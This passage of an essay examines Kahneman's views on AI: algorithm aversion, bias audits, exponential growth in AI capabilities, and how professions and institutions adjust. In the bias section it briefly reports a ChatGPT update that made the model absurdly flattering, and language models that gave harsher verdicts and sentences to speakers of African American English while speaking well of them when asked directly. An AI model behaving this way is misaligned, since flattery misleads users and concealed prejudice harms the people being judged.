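Trust has changed much less. In 2017, 78% of Americans told the American Automobile Association that they feared riding in a self-driving car (Dizikes, 2017, *3 Questions*). In the association's 2025 survey, about 60% of drivers were still afraid, 13% said they would trust one, and most of the rest were unsure. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* suggests one reason is that people need help comparing their own driving with the car's. Someone who believes she drives better than 80% of people has little reason to want a car that is only safer than the average driver.

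A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how serious the consequences of one machine error can be. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Hardly any human driver would knowingly do that. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. But the state also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, so it wasn't reacting only to the machine's error.

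So far Kahneman has been right about public opinion but only partly right about its consequences. By spring 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in a few cities. A robotaxi company can operate while most people remain afraid, as long as it has permission from regulators and enough willing passengers.

### Experiments on aversion and appreciation

The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that name. In most of their experiments, people used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and chose whether it would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat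 the person.

Research summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* found that people favour whichever forecaster seems most likely to give a nearly perfect answer. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts always miss by 5, while a person's are exactly right a quarter of the time and otherwise miss by 12. The person's average miss is larger, at 9, but the finding suggests people would favour the person, who is sometimes exactly right. The researchers concluded that in inherently uncertain areas, people won't accept algorithms just because the technology improves. If so, resistance should last longest for forecasts of human lives, where Kahneman thought nobody could predict much.

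*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of algorithm aversion when people estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph and could revise their estimates after seeing advice. They moved further towards the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. These findings support what Kahneman said about experts more than what he said about people in general.

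Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile such findings in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and didn't think the decision needed to take account of them as individuals. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. A general dislike of the artificial can't explain this reversal. But Kahneman's examples of sentencing and medical treatment fit the results, because people want those decisions to take account of their particular circumstances.

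By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, many of them for advice they might once have sought from a professional. This is hard to reconcile with an antipathy that all of us share. Still, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, and that freedom seems to matter a great deal. Dietvorst and colleagues found in a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly. Kahneman's last-word rule would take away this control. Everyday use therefore shows that people will take a machine's advice, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a verdict that no person could change.

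### When resistance is reasonable

Some of the resistance comes from the risk of bias rather than from psychology. An algorithm that learns from biased records can repeat the bias in every case it handles. Kahneman gave the example of a program that measures crime by arrests. If police arrest Black people disproportionately, its predictions will be racially biased.

Kahneman argued that biases in algorithms usually come from how people define the problem, and that an algorithm's faults are easier to find and correct than a person's. Human judges are biased too, he told *Issues in Science and Technology*, but the noise in their decisions hides it. A case from American health care supports his view. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that selected patients for extra help. The program predicted patients'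 medical costs instead of their illnesses, and hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could calculate this because they had the program's scores and the patients' records, and nobody could have audited thousands of doctors so precisely. But hospitals had already used the program on a vast number of patients.

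Feedback loops are harder to deal with. Two districts might have equal crime but different arrest totals, say 60 in one last year and 40 in the other. If a program sends patrols in the same proportion, and police make arrests where they patrol, the next year's figures will again be 60 and 40, and the program will appear to have been right. Kahneman conceded to Sydney Business Insights that predictions based on arrests could be self-reinforcing. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg raised feedback loops and the danger that conditions change after training. Kahneman agreed with both points but said that the errors were "detectable in principle". They can be detected, but only if someone collects evidence that the program hasn't influenced, such as surveys of crime victims. A change in the law can also make a bail program's training data out of date, and its errors will then show up only as the outcomes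 of new cases become known.

Kahneman's reply is half right for large AI models. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the Michigan Law Review, criticizes *Noise* for glossing over how AI works. A person can read a formula with eight variables line by line, but no one can read billions of learned numbers that way. Models are still much easier to test than people, because a researcher can run the same test thousands of times in an afternoon, which would be impossible with a judge. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models matching texts in African American English and standard American English. The models were more likely to convict the speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death.

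Training on human feedback had made the same models speak well of African Americans when asked about them directly, but had not removed their prejudice about dialect. A developer can therefore remove the visible sign of a bias and leave the bias in place. Sometimes a fix is fast, as in April 2025, when OpenAI began withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT absurdly flattering three days after releasing it. But the company's own tests had not prevented the release.

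Kahneman had little to say about accountability. When the interviewer for Jacobs asked how to keep AI from becoming unaccountable, he turned to who should have the last word. A Wisconsin court sent Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his score from a commercial risk program. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the program had arrived at the score, because the company kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that judges could keep using such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits and didn't determine the sentence. An algorithm's errors may well be easier to find than a judge's, but a defendant can't find them unless the company lets someone examine the method.

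## Whether people and institutions can adjust in time

Kahneman told the Observer in May 2021 that AI would clearly win against human intelligence, and that how people would adjust was "a fascinating problem". Futurism's *Nobel Winner* quotes him predicting "massive disruption" because technology was developing very rapidly, possibly exponentially, while "people are linear" and would not adapt easily to such change. He added that this was a problem for his children and grandchildren, not for him.

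Kahneman drew the comparison from Covid-19. He told Frueh (2022) that early in the pandemic he had been about to fly to France, which had only a hundred cases. That seemed few to him, but the number was doubling every couple of days. Doubling every two days turns 100 cases into 12,800 in two weeks, while adding 100 every two days gives only 800.

### Why people misjudge exponential growth

Psychologists had measured this error long before. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, presented as a yearly pollution index, and asked them to extend it. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be above 20,000. Often two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help, and neither did everyday experience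 with growth.

The error also affects people's savings. A deposit of $100 earning 10% a year grows to $1,745 in 30 years, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest expects $400. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), estimated that about a third of Americans ignore compounding entirely, and found that people with a stronger bias had accumulated less.

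Kahneman told the Observer that exponential phenomena were "almost impossible for us to grasp". This is too strong, because people can work out the doubling on paper even if their intuition may stay linear, and how growth is described matters a great deal. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, found that people did much better when told how long cases took to double than when told the daily growth rate.

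METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports progress in this more helpful form. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. They found that on mostly software tasks this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a length of one hour would grow to about 10 hours after one year and 100 after two. A linear thinker who saw the first doubling might expect another hour every 3.6 months, which gives 4.3 hours after one year and 7.7 after two.

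The difference is even larger for someone who wants to know how long she has to adjust. Suppose her typical project takes 40 hours. Under the linear forecast, it will be nearly 12 years before a model can complete such projects half the time, which is long enough for her to retrain or approach retirement. Under the exponential forecast, it will be 19 months.

The length of task that AI models could complete half the time was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, while the linear forecast for that date would have been under 7 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to new and harder tasks, and a model that fails half the time is not ready to work unsupervised.

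Exponential growth in a technical measure causes massive disruption only if its effects on people's lives grow at a similar rate, and Kahneman gave no reason to think they would. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and most people experienced this as a somewhat better computer each time they bought one.

Another of his findings makes the problem worse. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a habit he and Tversky called the "planning fallacy". His favourite example, which he also brought up with Walker, was a school textbook he and some colleagues were writing in Israel. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he says they expected to finish in about two years. One of them, asked about similar teams, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Their own book took eight. If a hospital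 or university makes both errors, the machines will arrive sooner than it expects and its own reforms will take longer.

### Kahneman's dates and his pessimism

Kahneman was reluctant to say when any of this would happen. In 2020 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that we have "no idea" what AI will look like in 30 years, and in 2023 he declined to predict how humans would control it. Between those two interviews, however, he told Jacobs that AI "taking over" was a relatively long-term problem, perhaps 40 years away, though he thought it could become threatening within a few decades. He didn't say what he meant by taking over, so it will be hard to judge precisely whether his guess was right.

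He was also a pessimist by temperament. "I'm optimistic on virtually nothing," he said on Conversations with Tyler. When someone asked what his grandchildren might be optimistic about, he declined to answer. He told Fridman that he found the prospect of human-level AI exciting and also "terrifying", but that he wouldn't be around to see it.

In a 2015 conversation published by Edge, Kahneman and Harari discussed whether most people might become economically unnecessary. Kahneman recalled that as a graduate student, more than 50 years earlier, he had thought computers would soon displace people, and had been wrong about the urgency. Harari compared such warnings to the boy who cried wolf, but said that the wolf came closer with every generation. He may be right, but a warning that people can repeat after each failed prediction is little help to someone choosing a career.

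### Leaders, experts and friendly robots

Kahneman gave the Observer human leadership as an example of what people might lose. He found it "rather frightening" to think what would happen to it once an AI demonstrably had far better business judgment.

Kahneman told Cowen that people develop reliable intuition only in a regular world, with a lot of practice and quick, clear feedback, and that chief executives rarely have these conditions. The same lack of feedback would make it hard to show that an AI makes better decisions than they do. Suppose an AI's big decisions turn out well 70% of the time and a chief executive's 60%. A researcher would need about 350 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No chief executive makes that many acquisitions, though an investor could pool the records of many companies.

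Even then, leaders might keep their positions but lose much of their authority. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human. But a chief executive who always follows the AI adds little, and one who overrules it and fails will have a hard time justifying the decision.

Experts could lose some of the esteem that comes from knowing things. Kahneman told Fridman that this used to be very important and was becoming less so, because in so many conversations somebody now says "let's look it up". He was talking about phones and similar devices, but language models go further because they also give explanations that people used to get from professionals.

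People may also lose motivation. Kahneman admitted to Frueh that procedures that make judgment more uniform carry a real risk of "demoralization and bureaucratization". He meant rules for reducing noise, such as structured job interviews, and did not mention AI. His rule that the algorithm should have the last word seems likely to carry the same risk, because it leaves a professional even less to decide than a checklist does. He thought organisations would have to learn how to reduce noise without demoralizing people.

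He was much more cheerful about care of the old. According to Kahneman, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then led Facebook's AI research, said at the 2017 conference on the economics of AI that humans would always prefer emotional contact with other humans. Kahneman called this "probably wrong" the next day. He argued that it is extremely easy to make things that people respond to emotionally, such as an expressive face, especially a baby-shaped one. He could imagine that many old people would rather be looked after by an always pleasant robot with a name and a personality than by their own children.

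He also expected robots to become good at reading people. In the 2018 interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman*, he imagined a robot that watched someone at home with a spouse and shared what it learned with every other robot. Its emotional intelligence would then grow very quickly.

Later experiments give each man some support. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025), people who read sympathetic replies written by AI found them more supportive if they believed a human had sent them. Some chose to wait for a human's reply rather than get an AI's at once. So a machine may produce the feelings Kahneman described, and people may still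 care who is responding, as LeCun thought. Neither study compared a robot's company with that of a son or daughter.

### Getting used to it, and the story of a life

Two of Kahneman's beliefs about happiness suggest different answers to whether people will be all right. He told Brynjolfsson that people "adapt and habituate to most of what they have", so he doubted that they were happier than in the past. If they get used to losses as readily as to gains, the pain of being overtaken by a machine should fade.

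But he also came to think that people don't try to be happy from moment to moment. He told Cowen that they want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and told Fridman that they want "a good story about their life". He gave up studying happiness largely because of this. So a surgeon who no longer operates may get used to her free afternoons and still feel dissatisfied with her life.

Research on unemployment suggests that both beliefs are right. Kahneman helped develop a method in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt during each. *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (Knabe and colleagues, 2010) used it to compare employed and unemployed Germans. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt sadder than employed people during similar activities. But their days were no worse on average, because they did more enjoyable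 things during the hours that employed people spent at work.

*Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas and colleagues, 2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully recover their former life satisfaction, even after they found work again. But *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied when they reached retirement. Their daily lives had changed little, but nobody expected them to have a job anymore.

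This last result offers some host of hope, because it suggests that losing a job hurts partly because people fall short of what others expect, and expectations can change. If machines overtook everyone in a profession at once, its members might feel it less as a personal failure. But the studies are about people who lost their jobs, and many professionals may keep theirs while knowing that a program does their main task better.

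Cowen suggested that it is oppressive to know exactly how many people are better than you, as chess players do. Kahneman replied that most people are protected by overestimating themselves, which he called "a blessing, undoubtedly". A program that regularly beats them would make it harder for them to keep overestimating themselves. Chess players have long gone without this protection, and plenty of them still enjoy the game.

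### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians are the first large group of experts to face this at the highest level. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but they objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They said this was harming mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

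Mathematicians described understanding as their goal long before machines began taking over their old one. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston described his profession's task as advancing human understanding of mathematics. He said that the controversy over a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem came from people's wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. A sceptic could still say that mathematicians discovered this goal just as machines took over the old one, but the earlier record counts against that. Kahneman might have been tempted to agree with the sceptic, because he thought that the reasons people give for their beliefs are mostly stories.

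The statement is therefore a good example of how experts can repair the story by keeping an old purpose but giving up the idea that being first to a proof is the best measure of it. It is less clear whether this will last. A Fields medallist already has a satisfying story, but a doctoral student needs a result to get a job, and departments have mostly hired people for what they proved. AI may also become better than mathematicians at explaining proofs. Understanding would still be valuable then, but people would no longer need mathematicians to provide it.

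Credit for mathematical work is also in dispute. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, published by Quanta Magazine in November 2026, reports that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. By then about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Mathematicians adopted the tools within months, a less linear adjustment than Kahneman feared, but they have not agreed on what to reward, and their institutions are taking longer to adjust.

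### Whether slow institutions help

In his 2015 conversation with Harari, Kahneman foresaw "a major disconnect" between rapid technological change and rigid social arrangements that would not keep up. He pressed Harari on what would follow if people became superfluous, and said that mass unemployment meant social unrest. Harari agreed that society changes more slowly than technology, but pointed out that it had changed very fast in the Industrial Revolution. Within 200 years, states and markets took over most of what families and villages had done, from schooling to care of the old. This didn't entirely reassure him, because it had taken more than a century of revolutions and wars to find ideas that suited the new industrial classes.

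Kahneman told Frueh that he had more confidence in institutions than in individuals to improve their thinking. An organisation can require every interviewer to score candidates on the same points before forming an overall opinion, while a person who resolves to be less biased usually fails. He was also more hopeful about businesses than courts, since noise costs an insurer money. But he never claimed that institutions were good at deciding what a profession is for, which is harder than improving a procedure.

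Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the slow adjustment Kahneman worried about will itself slow AI's effects. They agree that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve. They contrast this with the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Factories adopted electricity slowly. According to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and took about two more decades to reach half. To get the full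 benefit, owners had to rebuild factories laid out around a central steam engine.

Recent figures on adoption mostly fit this view. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026, though more than 60% do in computing and publishing. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before.

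Later stages of work can also hold up output. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it.

Slow adoption partly addresses Kahneman's worry. Exponential progress in technology is less likely to cause massive disruption if adoption is slow, and people have more time to adjust. A nurse or teacher starts using a new system only when her hospital or school adopts it, and by then others will have found some of its faults.

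Yet the delay is also an example of the rigidity he described, and it doesn't protect everyone. AI companies solved famous mathematics problems and posted the proofs without any mathematics department having to buy or approve anything. Similarly, an insurer that waits ten years to adopt AI can't stop a competitor from adopting it sooner, and its underwriters may then face ten years of change in one. Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend waiting. They value established institutions as a source of stability, but say that these need serious reform and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The extra time from slow adoption helps only people who use it to prepare, and people who judge the future by the last few months will see little reason to start.
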